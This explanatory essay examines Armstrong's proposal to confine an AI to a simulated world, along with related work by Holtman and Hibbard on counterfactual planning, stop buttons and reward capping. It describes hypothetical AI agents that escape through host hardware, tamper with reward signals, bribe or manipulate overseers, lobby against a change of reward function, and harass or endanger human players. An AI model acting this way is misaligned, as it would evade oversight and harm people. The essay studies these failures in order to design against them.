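# Confining an AI agent to a simulated world by writing its resource limits into its own algorithm

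## What the proposal is and which problem it addresses

Virtual-world confinement is a proposal for making a powerful AI system safe to use. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, set it out in short forum posts in 2015 and 2016. The AI he described has goals only about a simulated world. It is also a program inside that world, and its specification exactly defines its memory, speed and available actions. Armstrong hoped that such an AI would gain nothing, by its own standards, from more hardware or from influence over people. Its operators could watch what it does in the simulation and copy whatever looks useful.

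The proposal addresses a general worry in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. If a system plans better than its overseers, gaining control over them or over more computers may help it with almost any task. Armstrong follows a rule from *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015), the running index of his proposals: anyone who wants an AI to have a property should define it and then code it, because it won't arise on its own. The proposal therefore makes the AI's limits part of its algorithm.

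### Agents, utility functions and virtual machines

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) defines an agent as something that takes in information and chooses actions by a preference ordering. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, makes this definition more specific. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward, then takes an action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward.

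A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of a world. If u is the utility function and h a history, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of u(h), which is the average of u(h) over the histories that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. A utility function can refer to the state of the world itself, or of some other world, whereas reward is a number that reaches the agent through a channel. An agent that maximises reward benefits from anything that raises that number, including tampering with the channel. Saying that an agent "wants" something means only that plans which achieve it score higher.

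A virtual machine is a program that runs on one computer and imitates another whole computer, including its memory and basic instructions. Armstrong's proposal extends this idea from a computer to a world. A virtual world is a world defined completely by explicit rules, and a virtual agent is an agent that is a program in such a world. The host is what the virtual world depends on in reality, namely the physical computer and the people around it.

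"The simulation" can mean two things, and much of the argument over the proposal depends on distinguishing them. One is the abstract computation, a mathematical object fixed by the rules and a starting state. The other is the host's physical run of that computation. The run can go wrong if, for example, a memory chip flips a bit or an engineer edits a file, but this doesn't change the abstract computation, just as a faulty calculator doesn't change the digits of pi. Armstrong's *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* (2016) describes a virtual machine as a model that people try to make happen exactly in the real world. Statements about the model are exactly true within it, but whether they are true of the physical machine depends on how well the attempt succeeds.

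The Cartesian boundary is the assumption that an agent is separate from its world and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The name comes from Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning relies on this assumption, as does AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which has unlimited computing power, weighs every computable explanation of its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Marks distinguishes dualistic agents, which are outside their world, from embedded agents, which are part of it.

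Every real AI is embedded, since it runs on hardware that the world can damage and that the AI may be able to reach. The discussion under Bensinger (2014), *Bridge Collapse*, gives examples of mistakes a Cartesian agent would make. One reader imagined an agent that looks for spare computing power, fails to recognize its own hardware, and destroys itself by reprogramming it. Bensinger worried about an agent that edits its own camera to show paperclips and mistakes this for a change in the world. He didn't think he understood the pattern of such mistakes well enough to predict and stay ahead of them.

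In *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* (2015), Armstrong wrote that AIXI operates on the real world as if it existed in an abstract one, whereas his AI exists in the real world and operates on an abstract one. By 2016 he granted that physical machines only partly fit the idea of a sealed box or a Cartesian boundary. A boundary can hold exactly inside a virtual world, because the designer writes that world's laws, but it remains uncertain whether it holds when the program runs on a physical machine.

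### Why a goal about a simulation can lead outside it

One might expect an agent with purely virtual goals to leave the real world alone. There are two reasons why it might not.

A confined AI agent could change the simulation through the computer that hosts it. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, gave an early example in 2010 of an AI whose only goal is to make virtual paperclips. The AI could run a virtual factory on virtual energy, but it would achieve far more with physical control, because it could turn the universe into a computer and copy paperclips straight into memory. The commenter suggested phrasing the goal so that the AI would treat an opening to the outside as an error to patch and any use of it as cheating. Another participant replied that someone would still have to prove that the goal stays stable, and Armstrong's proposal needs a similar proof.

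An AI could also affect the outside world through its host without manipulating hardware. In a comment on *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, a reader described an AI whose only goal is to win an online shooting game. It could trace its opponents' addresses, identify them and use the game's chat to unnerve them with private details. The reader argued that the AI's motivation includes reality as long as reality has a causal influence on the model. Another reader replied that Armstrong's AI is different because its designers give it a complete world model, and it plans within that model as it might look for the shortest path through a maze.

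Both readers seem right, but about different systems. A shooting game takes keystrokes from human players, so people outside the game help determine what happens in it. A virtual world that runs on its own rules from a fixed starting state has no such inputs, though the experimenters may still restart it with changes. A third reader pointed out that an AI tasked with curing simulated patients might conclude that the real cure is to stop the people outside from giving them cancer. The reply was that the goal must refer only to the model and that the operators should reset the AI between episodes.

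The other reason is computing power. An agent with more memory and more computational steps will usually find better plans for a virtual world, even if that world's rules don't change. In a familiar thought experiment, an AI's only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers. No event on Earth can change whether the conjecture is true, yet the AI might convert the planet into a supercomputer to work on the proof.

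*Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, uses human behaviour to argue for a similar conclusion. An agent that cares about only a small part of the world may still act on much more of it to get what it wants. People live near the Earth's surface, but they dig giant mines for metal and put satellites into space to transmit data. They don't eat silage, but they make a lot of it to feed cattle.

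This argument is good wherever a causal path leads from the means to what the agent prefers, as when ore becomes spoons or silage becomes beef. If the goal concerns the physical run, such a path exists, because whoever controls the host controls the run. If the goal concerns the abstract computation, that path disappears, because nothing done to the host can change what the rules imply. More computing power would still help, as the Riemann example shows, because an agent that picks its actions by calculation can calculate better with more hardware, whatever those actions are about. A purely virtual goal therefore addresses only half of the problem, so the proposal also writes the agent's resource limits (its memory, its number of computing steps and its set of actions) into the definition of the agent.

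### Barriers, ignorance and irrelevance

Designers who want to confine an AI can work on its surroundings, on its beliefs, or on its goals and limits.

The most familiar way to confine an AI is to put barriers around its computer, such as a sealed room, no network connection, or a narrow channel for answers. In *New(ish) AI control ideas*, Armstrong listed the stock objections that defeat most proposals for AI control, and several apply to barriers: the AI is much smarter than its keepers, it can hack the setup, and it can manipulate people. He also noted that adding a restriction encourages an AI to hack the restriction rather than obey it. A barrier doesn't change the AI's goal, so an agent with something to gain outside still has a reason to get past it. One reader thought that limits on sensors and actuators might greatly lengthen the time an agent needs to escape. That seems fair, and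 a builder could also put barriers around a virtual agent.

Confinement by ignorance keeps the agent from learning that there is an outside. The LessWrong post *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* proposes raising a community of AIs in a simulated universe where they believe they are humans, so that they won't want to escape a prison they don't know exists. Their operators could pause and rewind time and listen to their inner monologues. Commenters were sceptical. One compared the plan to a group of ten-year-olds trying to deceive a brilliant and manipulative adult, and another expected that any computational shortcuts in the simulation would leave traces the inhabitants could find. The poster replied that an agent which doesn't know it is in a box poses a different problem from one that does, provided that information enters the simulated world only at its construction and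 afterwards only flows out. But the post also allows operators to influence the AIs through dreams and to enter the world by taking over minor characters, which violates that condition.

Related ideas have continued to appear since that exchange. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) recommends using simulation sandboxes to test and improve AIs safely before they matter in the real world. If Anyone Builds It, in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, discusses a variant in which the AI never becomes sure whether it has reached the real world, and objects that current AIs can already tell in many situations when they are being tested. Any such scheme depends on the agent being mistaken or unsure about whether its world is real, which is harder to maintain the more capable the agent is. Armstrong, who never intended his AI to leave its virtual world, had a separate objection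 to using such worlds as tests. He wrote that a stripped-down world differs too much from the real one for an AI's good behaviour there to justify releasing it.

Armstrong's own proposal is to confine the agent by making the outside world irrelevant to it. Nothing outside can advance the agent's goal or usefully relax its limits, so in principle it could know all about its host and still have no use for the knowledge. The line between irrelevance and ignorance isn't perfectly sharp, however. The reader who defended Armstrong's AI as a pure planner also said that it would not believe in the real world at all, because its designers had fixed its model in advance. A critic replied that an AI that can't update an inaccurate world model isn't a very good AI. Such a planner is ignorant in a sense, but nobody has to maintain a deception, since it never tries to infer what kind of world it is in.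 The planner's defender left open whether anyone can build a capable agent like that.

### The texts, and the steps of a design

According to the dates in *New(ish) AI control ideas*, Armstrong published two posts on 24 August 2015. *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* introduced goals about an abstract room and suggested that the more of the AI its designers could move into the room the better, perhaps eventually all of it. *The virtual AI within its virtual world* developed the idea of moving the whole AI inside. *How the virtual AI controls itself* followed on 9 September 2015, and *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, a reworking after discussions with a colleague, on 11 March 2016. A shorter piece, *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, came out in June 2016. Alex Mennen returned to the subject in *Safely and Usefully Spectating on AIs Optimizing Over Toy Worlds*, which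 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, listed among new forum posts on 27 August 2018 (MIRI (2018) doesn't give the exact day it was posted). Mennen had worked on a related question earlier. By February 2014, Bensinger was citing his variant of AIXI, which has preferences about its environment rather than about its inputs, as the original does.

A design along these lines involves the following steps.

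1. The builder defines a virtual world by explicit rules, together with a utility function that concerns the history of that world and nothing else.
2. The builder places the agent inside the world as a program and fixes its memory, computing steps and actions in its specification.
3. The builder frames the agent's task so that extra computing power from the host is worth nothing to it, which is the purpose of a program that Armstrong called Q.
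4. The builder decides how the agent responds to a break, meaning any event in the physical run that the rules of the virtual world do not allow; in Armstrong's design of March 2016 it shuts itself down.
5. If nobody can specify the agent completely, the builder limits the run instead.
6. The builder produces working code and checks that neither a programming error nor the training process has given the agent some other goal.
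7. People study what the agent did in the virtual world and work out which of its results hold in the real one.

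## Defining the world and a goal that concerns nothing else

The design starts with a world and a goal that refers to nothing outside it. Armstrong's example in *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!* is a sealed room containing one person, enough food, drink, air, energy and entertainment for a month, programmable surgical tools, equipment for mixing chemicals and a loudspeaker. The room exists only as a very detailed model. Commands enter it and results leave it through defined channels, and the AI's preferences concern only what happens inside. The person has cancer, and the AI's goal is to produce a history of the room in which the person is alive and cancer-free.

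### A box with no outside

Builders of a physical box have to cut it off from the rest of the universe, either with hardware or by restricting what the AI is motivated to do, but an abstract box has nothing outside it. Let a be a list of commands, and let f be the function, fixed by the room's rules and starting state, that turns each list into a history of the room. Given a utility function u, the agent looks for the list that maximizes u(f(a)), averaged over any chance events in the room. Nothing in this expression refers to the host, so its value doesn't depend on which computer calculates it, or on whether any computer does.

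A model of this kind is a specification, whereas a scientific model is a theory. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, explains the difference with a game in which a player throws two dice and adds the numbers. Suppose someone sees two ones and a score of 12. The model is false if it is a theory of the game, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. Likewise, if the host's memory disagrees with the rules of Armstrong's room, the host is in error.

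Armstrong called the arrangement an inverse of AIXI's Cartesian boundary. Hutter's mathematics puts AIXI's computation outside the world it acts on, which is false of any machine that someone could build. With the abstract room the separation is true by definition, because the designer wrote the room's rules and left the agent's computer out of them. No command can damage the computer that issues it, since the room contains no such computer. (Armstrong suggested moving a limited subagent, and eventually the whole AI, into an extension of the room, which changes this picture.)

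Armstrong's example AI has a secondary goal that fits the scheme badly, which is to output the results of its process. Whether a result reaches the operators depends on the host, so this goal gives the agent some reason to keep the host running and the output channel open. It seems safer to drop the secondary goal and let the operators read the record of the run themselves.

Armstrong wanted the simulated person in the room to be obedient and dumb, so that the AI would have no need to manipulate them and couldn't use them for complicated work, such as building another general intelligence inside the room. He thought that risk was low anyway because the new intelligence should also want effects only within the room, but this assumes it would share its maker's goal. He also proposed asking the AI whether the room's history contains a general intelligence, and changing the room until the answer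 is no. He preferred this to a prohibition because a prohibition, unlike a question, would give the AI a reason to look for gaps in an imperfect definition of general intelligence.

Commenters objected that an excellent simulation of a cancer patient might be conscious, which would make the room a torture chamber. Armstrong admitted he hadn't considered this moral problem, but replied that the patient was only the first example he thought of and that safer ones surely exist.

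An accurate model of a room is far beyond what anyone can write down. Armstrong thought it would require at least a whole-brain emulation, a simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to behave as the person would, and he regarded the use of poorer models as an unsolved problem. He thought people could already specify the model completely for problems closer to abstract mathematics. Confinement doesn't depend on accuracy, however, because a goal about a room with the wrong chemistry still concerns only that room. The builder needs an accurate model only to learn about the real world from the results.

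### What "win this game" refers to

A virtual game might store its board in the host's memory and send the agent a score after each move. A designer who tells the agent to win this game may have given it a goal about the memory, the score signal, or the abstract computation. As long as the host works properly, all three goals lead to the same moves, so the designer can't tell which goal the agent has by watching it win. The goals lead to different actions once the agent can tamper with the host.

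An agent with a goal about memory is trying to make certain memory cells hold a winning position. If it can write to those cells directly, it doesn't need to play. Afterwards it would benefit from keeping people away from the machine, because someone might correct the cells or cut the power. The imagined AI that copies virtual paperclips straight into memory has this kind of goal.

If the agent's goal is about the signal, even the board is unimportant. In Holtman's physical version, a sensor counts the paperclips a factory makes and sends the count to input registers in the agent's computer. The designer defines the reward as the number in those registers. The agent can then increase its reward by making more paperclips, altering the sensor to report higher numbers, or altering its own computer to put higher numbers in the registers directly. Tampering might produce a count as large as 10^10000,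 so the agent would prefer it even with only a 1% chance of success. The agent would also be mostly indifferent to the circuits between its input and output registers. It might push them aside to reach the registers, and so crash itself or destroy safety software.

Holtman proposes to discourage tampering by capping the reward at some number M per time step. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay, so no plan can be worth more than B = M/(1 − γ). He would also surround the sensor and the computer with alarms, and subtract a multiple of B whenever an alarm goes off. With a multiple of 200, a plan that has a 99% chance of evading the alarms still carries an expected penalty of 2B, which is more than it could gain. But this assumes that the agent predicts the alarms correctly and that nobody has overlooked an easy, reliable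 way to fool them.

An agent whose goal concerns only the abstract computation gains nothing by tampering with the running game. If it overwrites the board with a winning position, the host computer is now running a different game, and the original rules still imply the same result for each list of moves. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, describes a chess machine that may lose to another machine and calculates that the solution is to smash its opponent. This makes sense if the goal concerns a physical match. But if the opponent is a program within the rules of a virtual world, smashing the computer that runs it doesn't change any of its moves. Extra hardware would still help the agent find better moves, as with the Riemann hypothesis.

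It's easy to define a goal over a simulation without settling this question. Hibbard proposes testing AI designs in a simulated environment, with a utility function that refers to histories of that environment and not to the real one. He argues that the tested agent would not want to escape, as a person shut in a simulation would, because its motives, unlike human ones, don't concern the real world. But he warns that the agent might bribe its human users by offering to act for them in the real world if they altered the simulation in its favour. As a precaution, he proposes finishing the simulation before anyone looks at it, so that the users see any offer too late to alter the simulation.

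The bribe is worth making only if a change made by the users counts as part of the history that the agent cares about. This is true if the agent's goal is about the physical run, but not if it is about what the original rules imply. Hibbard's precaution is still sensible because a designer may get the goal wrong, but an exact definition would remove the motive that makes the precaution necessary.

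### Is a planner with a fixed model too weak?

The reader who imagined an AI going after its human opponents in an online shooter added that it might make false emergency calls to send armed police to their homes. The game's rules alone don't define f, because the result also depends on the opponents' keystrokes. An agent trying to win therefore has to model the people it is playing against.

A commenter defending Armstrong under *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* replied that the room, with its fixed model, is just a very large mathematical problem. The commenter compared the AI to a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that receives a formal description of its world and takes the actions it can prove are best. A planner like this never represents the players or the experimenters, so it cannot consider any plan that involves them.

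The critic answered that such an AI would be too narrow-minded to be dangerous or very useful. Given a simulation of blood flow and a scalpel, it would make a superb surgical machine, but it would never surprise anyone. It couldn't invent a tool, because it couldn't add the tool to its model. The critic asked how designers who did let it add tools would stop it from inventing ways to manipulate the experimenters. The critic also thought that anyone able to model a problem this completely could get an almost equally good result from an evolutionary algorithm.

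Much of this criticism confuses learning the rules with learning what follows from them. The rules of chess fit on a page, and players have been finding new consequences of them for centuries. A new surgical instrument is an arrangement of matter, and a room's detailed physical laws already determine how every arrangement of its matter behaves, so the planner can use the instrument without revising its model. Another commenter made a similar point by asking whether people can invent anything when they have only a few kinds of particle to work with. Manipulating the experimenters is different, because no arrangement of matter in the room is an experimenter outside it.

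The critic is right that the planner can't correct a false model. If the room is wrong about how a tumour responds to a drug, the planner will exploit the error and never find out. This doesn't make it worse at achieving its goal in the room, but it may make the results worthless to people. One commenter suggested that the simulation could pause whenever events go beyond established science, so that the operators could do the relevant experiment and feed the result back in. This would improve accuracy, but it would also let the outside world determine part of the room's history, as the players' keystrokes do in the shooter. It would be safer to treat each correction as a new room and start a new agent in it.

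Another commenter's objection is harder to answer. No computer could try every list of commands in a room that contains a whole human body, so a practical planner has to build simpler models of the room and learn which ones work. The commenter argued that the designers would need to prove that every model the AI could form represents only the room, and that this seems at least as hard as boxing an AI any other way. The commenter thought running a solver on a fixed problem was fine, but wrote that a solver isn't a self-improving AI.

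The planner could learn entirely from trial runs of the room, which would limit what it is exposed to. But the emulated patient would presumably remember the real world, including its computers, so a planner that studied the patient closely enough could learn that there is an outside. The defender's claim that the planner never represents people outside the room is therefore too strong for a capable planner that learns. Safety would then have to come from the goal, which gives the planner no use for such knowledge. The defender seems to have the stronger argument about capability, at least in principle, but nobody in the exchange showed how to guarantee that a planner that learns will keep its original goal.

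### Learning one world and planning in another

Koen Holtman, a researcher in Eindhoven, developed a method he calls counterfactual planning, in which an agent does not have to plan with everything it has learned, as the critic assumed it must. He designed the method for artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. The agent learns a model of its surroundings, and its designer specifies a separate planning model that differs from reality in some chosen respect. The agent finds the best action in the planning model and performs it in the real world.

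Holtman defines a learning world and a planning world. In the learning world, S(s′, s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent keeps a record of states and actions, and its learning system turns this record into a prediction function L. Holtman calls the learning reasonable if, after some time, L is always a good enough approximation of S. The planning world is a calculation that the agent sets up anew at every time step. It starts from the current state and uses L to predict what each action leads to. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of γ^t·R_t, where R_t is the reward t steps ahead. The agent is a factual planner if the planning world is the best available forecast, and a counterfactual planner if the designer has made the forecast wrong on purpose.

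This is useful for designing a stop button. In the learning world, pressing the button makes the agent do nothing from then on. The designer leaves this effect out of the planning world, where the agent keeps acting after someone presses the button. Preventing someone from pressing it therefore doesn't itself raise a plan's score, so the agent has no direct reason to plan for that.

Holtman's other main example is a terminal through which people can replace the agent's reward function. Suppose the current function counts new paperclips, and the agent can either make ten of them or type in a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. A factual planner types in the new function because it predicts the rewards that would follow. In the counterfactual version, the designer changes the planning world so that the present reward function scores every future step, whatever anyone types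 later. Typing then produces no reward, so the agent makes paperclips.

Holtman defines an agent as indifferent to a variable X in the planning world if the expected utility of that world stays the same whatever rule replaces the one that determines X. A designer can often check this by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If the agent's decisions affect X, but no chain of arrows runs from a decision through X to a reward, the agent is indifferent to X. Holtman calls this almost a tautology.

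About six months earlier, Holtman (2020) had proved more specific results in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, which builds a terminal agent by another route. Whenever the reward function changes from p to i, the agent receives an extra reward of V_p − V_i, the future reward it could expect under the old function minus what it could expect under the new one. Holtman proves that this agent always chooses the same action as an agent that optimises the current function and assumes that function will never change, provided the terminal correctly reports both the previous and current functions. He also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals if the terminal is also suitably shielded, a condition he found surprisingly hard to put into ordinary words. The 2021 terminal agent behaves exactly as this one does.

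Holtman illustrated the result with a simulated car factory. At first, the agent receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth action, people change the reward for a petrol car to −2. In each step the agent can build ten cars of either type, or build nine petrol cars and spend what is left on lobbying to delay the change. Over 25 steps, an agent without the extra reward lobbied, and with enough lobbying power it prevented the change. The agent with the extra reward never lobbied, however effective lobbying was.

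These proofs cover the signal from the terminal, not the physical terminal. Holtman points out that a paperclip-making agent may still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. It may also block access to a stop button to make its threats against people more effective, or build a second agent that has no stop button. He considers the general problem of stopping such subagents unsolved. All these difficulties arise because his agent acts in the real world. For its actions to be useful, its planning world has to resemble reality in most respects, which means including scrap metal and people.

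Armstrong's agent sends its commands only to the virtual world, so its designer can leave out everything else. In Holtman's terms, no chain of arrows can run through the host to the agent's utility, because the host isn't in the diagram. Armstrong's agent therefore has fewer reasons to interfere with its surroundings, but it does no direct work in them. Holtman describes an extreme case of the same trade-off, in which a designer deletes all of an agent's rewards. This makes the agent indifferent to everything, but its goal no longer affects its behaviour.

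Holtman also answers an objection that people could make to Armstrong, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice its safety mechanisms obstruct its goal and remove them. Holtman replies that this treats the agent in the planning world and the agent in the learning world as the same agent. Only the agent in the planning world has the goal, and the mechanisms don't exist in that world. This seems correct for a program that matches his definitions, but it gives no assurance about a trained program that people merely hope has this structure.

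### Later runs of the same agent

Operators would probably run an agent like Armstrong's many times, on the same problem or similar ones. If the agent's utility depends on the results of later runs, it has a reason to influence the people who set up those runs, for example by making an easy problem look like the natural next choice. *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!* therefore requires that the agent have no preferences about future versions of itself, and suggests resetting it or giving it a high discount rate.

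Resetting means that the operators erase the agent's memory and return the world to its starting state after each run, or episode. The designer also has to define utility on the history of a single episode, because an agent whose utility adds up the results of all episodes still benefits from a good result in a later one, even if it won't remember the current one. Hibbard does this by fixing the time at which the simulation ends and counting nothing after it.

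Discounting makes later events matter less, but not irrelevant. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has about 0.00004 of its full weight. An ordinary reward would then be negligible, but a reward of 10^10000 would still outweigh everything else. If the designer also caps the reward at M per step, all rewards from step 1,000 onwards are worth less than half a percent of M in total, and the agent would sacrifice very little for them.

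A designer can instead make the agent plan only N steps ahead, as Holtman does. Such an agent never begins a project that takes more than N steps to produce a reward. But it plans again at every step, so the period it plans for keeps moving forward. Near the end of an episode, its plans could extend into the next one unless the designer also fixes an end point.

Discounts and horizons have a further problem if they count steps of the virtual world. A host could pause for a year between two virtual steps, and the agent's utility would be discounted no more than if it had paused for a millisecond. A short horizon in virtual steps therefore doesn't limit how long the agent's computation may run on the host.

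Armstrong also mentioned barriers to acausal trade as a way to make the agent indifferent to what its future versions achieve. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other's choices. Two runs of the same program are well placed for it because each can expect the other to reason as it does, and erasing the agent's memory wouldn't change that. A run whose utility depends only on its own episode has no direct interest in another run's success, but it might still help that run if it expects help in return. It would benefit only if other runs could affect the history that its utility refers to. This is possible if the goal concerns a physical run that people might alter, but not if it concerns only what fixed rules imply.

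## Writing memory, speed and actions into the agent's specification

The planner for the abstract room calculates its list of commands outside the room, and the room's rules don't limit how much memory or time it uses. A designer could limit the host computer instead, but disks get replaced, processors change speed with temperature, and engineers add machines. In *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!*, Armstrong observed that hard drive space and processing speed become exact if the designer defines them inside the virtual world.

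### From a limited subagent to the whole AI

Armstrong first applied this to a subagent, a smaller program that the main AI creates to deal with the room on its behalf. He thought this would be safer than giving the main AI unrestricted access to the room's inputs and outputs. The subagent's computer is in an extension of the room that doesn't have to obey the laws of physics. The extension can be an abstract model of computation, such as a row of memory cells with a rule for changing them, connected to the room by fixed channels. The subagent's million bits of memory are then part of the definition of its world, as the 64 squares are part of the definition of a chessboard.

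The lock world is a very small virtual world that shows what such limits do. It accepts one string of eight bits and then ends. One of the 256 possible strings opens the lock and gives utility 1, and the others give 0. The rules contain a scrambling function h and a target value, and a string s opens the lock if h(s) equals the target. The agent knows h and the target, but it has no quick way to run h backwards, so it has to test candidates one at a time. It has 10,000 steps, and each test takes 50, including bookkeeping.

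The agent can therefore test 200 strings. If none works, it can still submit one of the 56 it hasn't tested. Its chance of success is 200/256 + (56/256) × (1/56) = 201/256, or about 79%. The lock is deterministic because h and the target determine which string works, so the 79% is the share of locks the agent would open if the designer drew the target at random.

Suppose this agent is a subagent written by a main AI that has the whole host to itself. The main AI can test all 256 strings and then write a subagent whose only instruction is to submit the right one. The subagent stays within its limits, but the search took place outside them. With a 60-bit lock, the main AI would also benefit from a faster host. A cap on the subagent's memory limits how much the main AI can pass on, but passing on the right string here takes only eight bits.

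Limits on a subagent therefore don't limit the planning behind it. This is a reason to put the whole AI inside the virtual world, as Armstrong did in *The virtual AI within its virtual world*. In *How the virtual AI controls itself*, Armstrong (2015) describes the AIs of his earlier posts as processes in virtual worlds and compares this to an idea from cousin_it, a LessWrong contributor.

In Armstrong's notation, V is a virtual world that takes a single input string, O, and u is a utility function over that world. P is a complete specification of an algorithm, including the virtual machine that runs it and the memory it can use. The lock world is a simple case of V in which O is a string of eight bits.

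Moving the AI inside doesn't entirely solve the problem of work done beforehand, because the limits apply to running P, not to writing or training it. A programmer with a large computer could put the combination into the code, and so could a training process that had practised on the same lock. In the lock world, the designer can prevent this by drawing the combination after the code is final. In a room with a patient, the designer may want the code to contain medical knowledge, but then the limits understate the computing behind the agent's plans.

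### Choosing the machine

The designer must first define a step. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, following a finite table of rules. With a larger alphabet, one symbol can stand for several old ones, so the same calculation takes fewer steps. A limit of 10,000 steps therefore means little until the designer fixes the alphabet and the table. If a machine could test a string in a single instruction, 10,000 steps would be enough to open every lock.

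The designer next chooses the amount of memory, in bits. This should include everything that changes during the run, such as the machine's current place in its program. A machine with m bits has at most 2^m states, and if it receives no input and returns to an earlier state, it repeats itself forever. With 13 bits it has at most 8,192 states, so it would halt or start repeating before it had run for 10,000 steps, whereas 14 bits allow 16,384 states. A real search program would need far more memory, because it has to store its code, the current candidate and the unfinished calculation of h. The designer also has to define what happens when the program tries to write past the last cell, and the simplest rule is that the write has no effect.

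Speed is the number of steps the agent gets per tick of world time. The lock world waits for its one input, so thinking longer only uses up steps. In the room, the patient's cancer grows while the agent calculates. If each tick is a simulated millisecond and the agent gets 10,000 steps per tick, it has ten million steps per simulated second. A faster host finishes that second sooner for the people watching, but it doesn't give the agent more steps in it. The designer must also specify what the world receives if the agent runs out of time. In the lock world this can be the empty string, which Armstrong writes as ∅, with utility 0.

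Finally, the designer lists the actions. In the lock world these are the 256 strings and ∅, and in the room they are the commands to its equipment. No command sends a message over the host's network, so the specification doesn't need a rule against sending one.

Even with a short list of actions, an agent might use the matter and tools in the room to build a computer that does some of its calculations. The agent's own memory would stay the same, but it would have more computing power than its specification suggests. A designer could prevent this by making the room too small or its physics too simple for building computers. Alternatively, the designer could accept it and treat the whole virtual world as the limit, since the agent would gain only computing that the world's rules already allow.

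### Giving the program its own code

If the agent is to reason about what a program with its own limits can do, it needs access to its own specification. This looks impossible at first. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself alongside anything else, because the copy would have to be shorter than the original. A quine avoids the problem by storing part of its text as data and reconstructing the whole from that part. The following line, in the programming language Python, calculates its own length:

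`s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))`

The text between the quotation marks is a template for the whole line. The expression `s%s` inserts the template into itself at the place marked `%r`, adding the quotation marks, and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The result is the complete line, and the program prints 41, the number of characters in the line, without opening the file that contains it. Replacing `len` with another function in both places gives a program that applies that function to its own code.

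The logician Stephen Kleene proved that this is always possible. According to one form of his recursion theorem, for any program G with two inputs there is a program p such that p(x) = G(p, x) for every x. A programmer can therefore write G to take the finished program's code as an input, and the theorem guarantees a program p that computes the same result from x alone.

Armstrong writes the program he wants as Q(V, Q, T), where T is a utility threshold. This is slightly loose, because Q takes three inputs, while the statement Q examines is about what a program returns given only V. He needs a program p such that p(V) = Q(V, p, T), and the recursion theorem guarantees that one exists. The machine description, memory size and step limit are finite texts, so p can contain them as data and combine them with its own code to form a complete specification.

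The quine takes up memory because the program stores a template as well as its working instructions. The designer doesn't need a quine if the machine lets a program read its own code from memory.

In a virtual world, a program's description of itself can be complete because it ends at the rules of the virtual machine. Nothing lies beneath those rules as far as the abstract computation is concerned, and p can contain them in full. A quine on a physical computer always leaves something out, since the word `print` means nothing without the Python interpreter, which depends on a processor, which in turn depends on physics. Nobody can write that last level of the description with certainty.

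### Code and running state

Armstrong's March 2016 version, *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, assumes that the AI has an internal model of the entire virtual machine, including itself. A familiar objection is that no agent can contain a full model of itself. A perfectly detailed map of a country, spread out inside that country, for example, would have to show itself, including the smaller map on it, and so on without end. The usual reply is that an agent can have an exact description of itself by quining.

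The reply is correct about code, but the code is only part of a running program. After 6,000 steps, the agent in the lock world still has the same code it started with, but it has tested 120 strings and its memory records how far it has got.

The objection is correct about the running state. Suppose the agent has m bits in total and uses k of them, fewer than m, to model itself. The model can take 2^k forms, but the machine has 2^m possible states, so some different states must share the same model. The agent therefore can't exactly model its current state in every case, though it may in some, such as when most of its memory is blank and a short description covers it.

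The agent in the lock world can also work out its earlier states by simulating itself from the beginning, because it receives nothing during its run and so its code and starting state determine everything that follows. But if it takes ten steps to simulate one, then by step 9,000 it would have reconstructed only its first 900 steps and would have little time left to look for the combination.

It is harder for an agent to predict its own choice. A program can be written to predict which string it will submit and then submit a different one. Either its prediction is wrong or it never finishes predicting. So no prediction method works for every program that uses it on itself. An agent can still prove general facts from its code, such as that it always stops within 10,000 steps, or that it submits an untested string only after 200 tests have failed.

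The agent seems to need facts of this kind to reason about a program with fixed limits. It doesn't need to know the current value of every bit of its memory, but it would need some information about its running state to notice when the host has corrupted that state. Armstrong's phrase about a model of the entire machine is therefore best taken to mean the rules, the code and the limits, plus a compressed or partial account of the memory's contents.

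### Optimality under fixed limits

Choosing an action takes computation, which takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) concluded that perfectly rational agents don't exist in any non-trivial environment. They contrasted perfect rationality with calculative rationality, the ability to eventually find the choice that would have been best when deliberation began. In the lock world, an agent that submits only after finding the right string is calculatively rational, but on 56 of the 256 possible locks it runs out of steps and submits nothing.

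Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality as a better standard. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has higher expected utility. For a single known lock, the best program is the one that already contains the combination. If the target is random and testing is the only way to learn about it, the best a program can do is 201/256, which the agent described above achieves. Such a result holds for only one formal machine, which is inconvenient for a general theory of AI but isn't a drawback in Armstrong's design, because the designer has chosen one machine and wants the agent's task to be about that machine.

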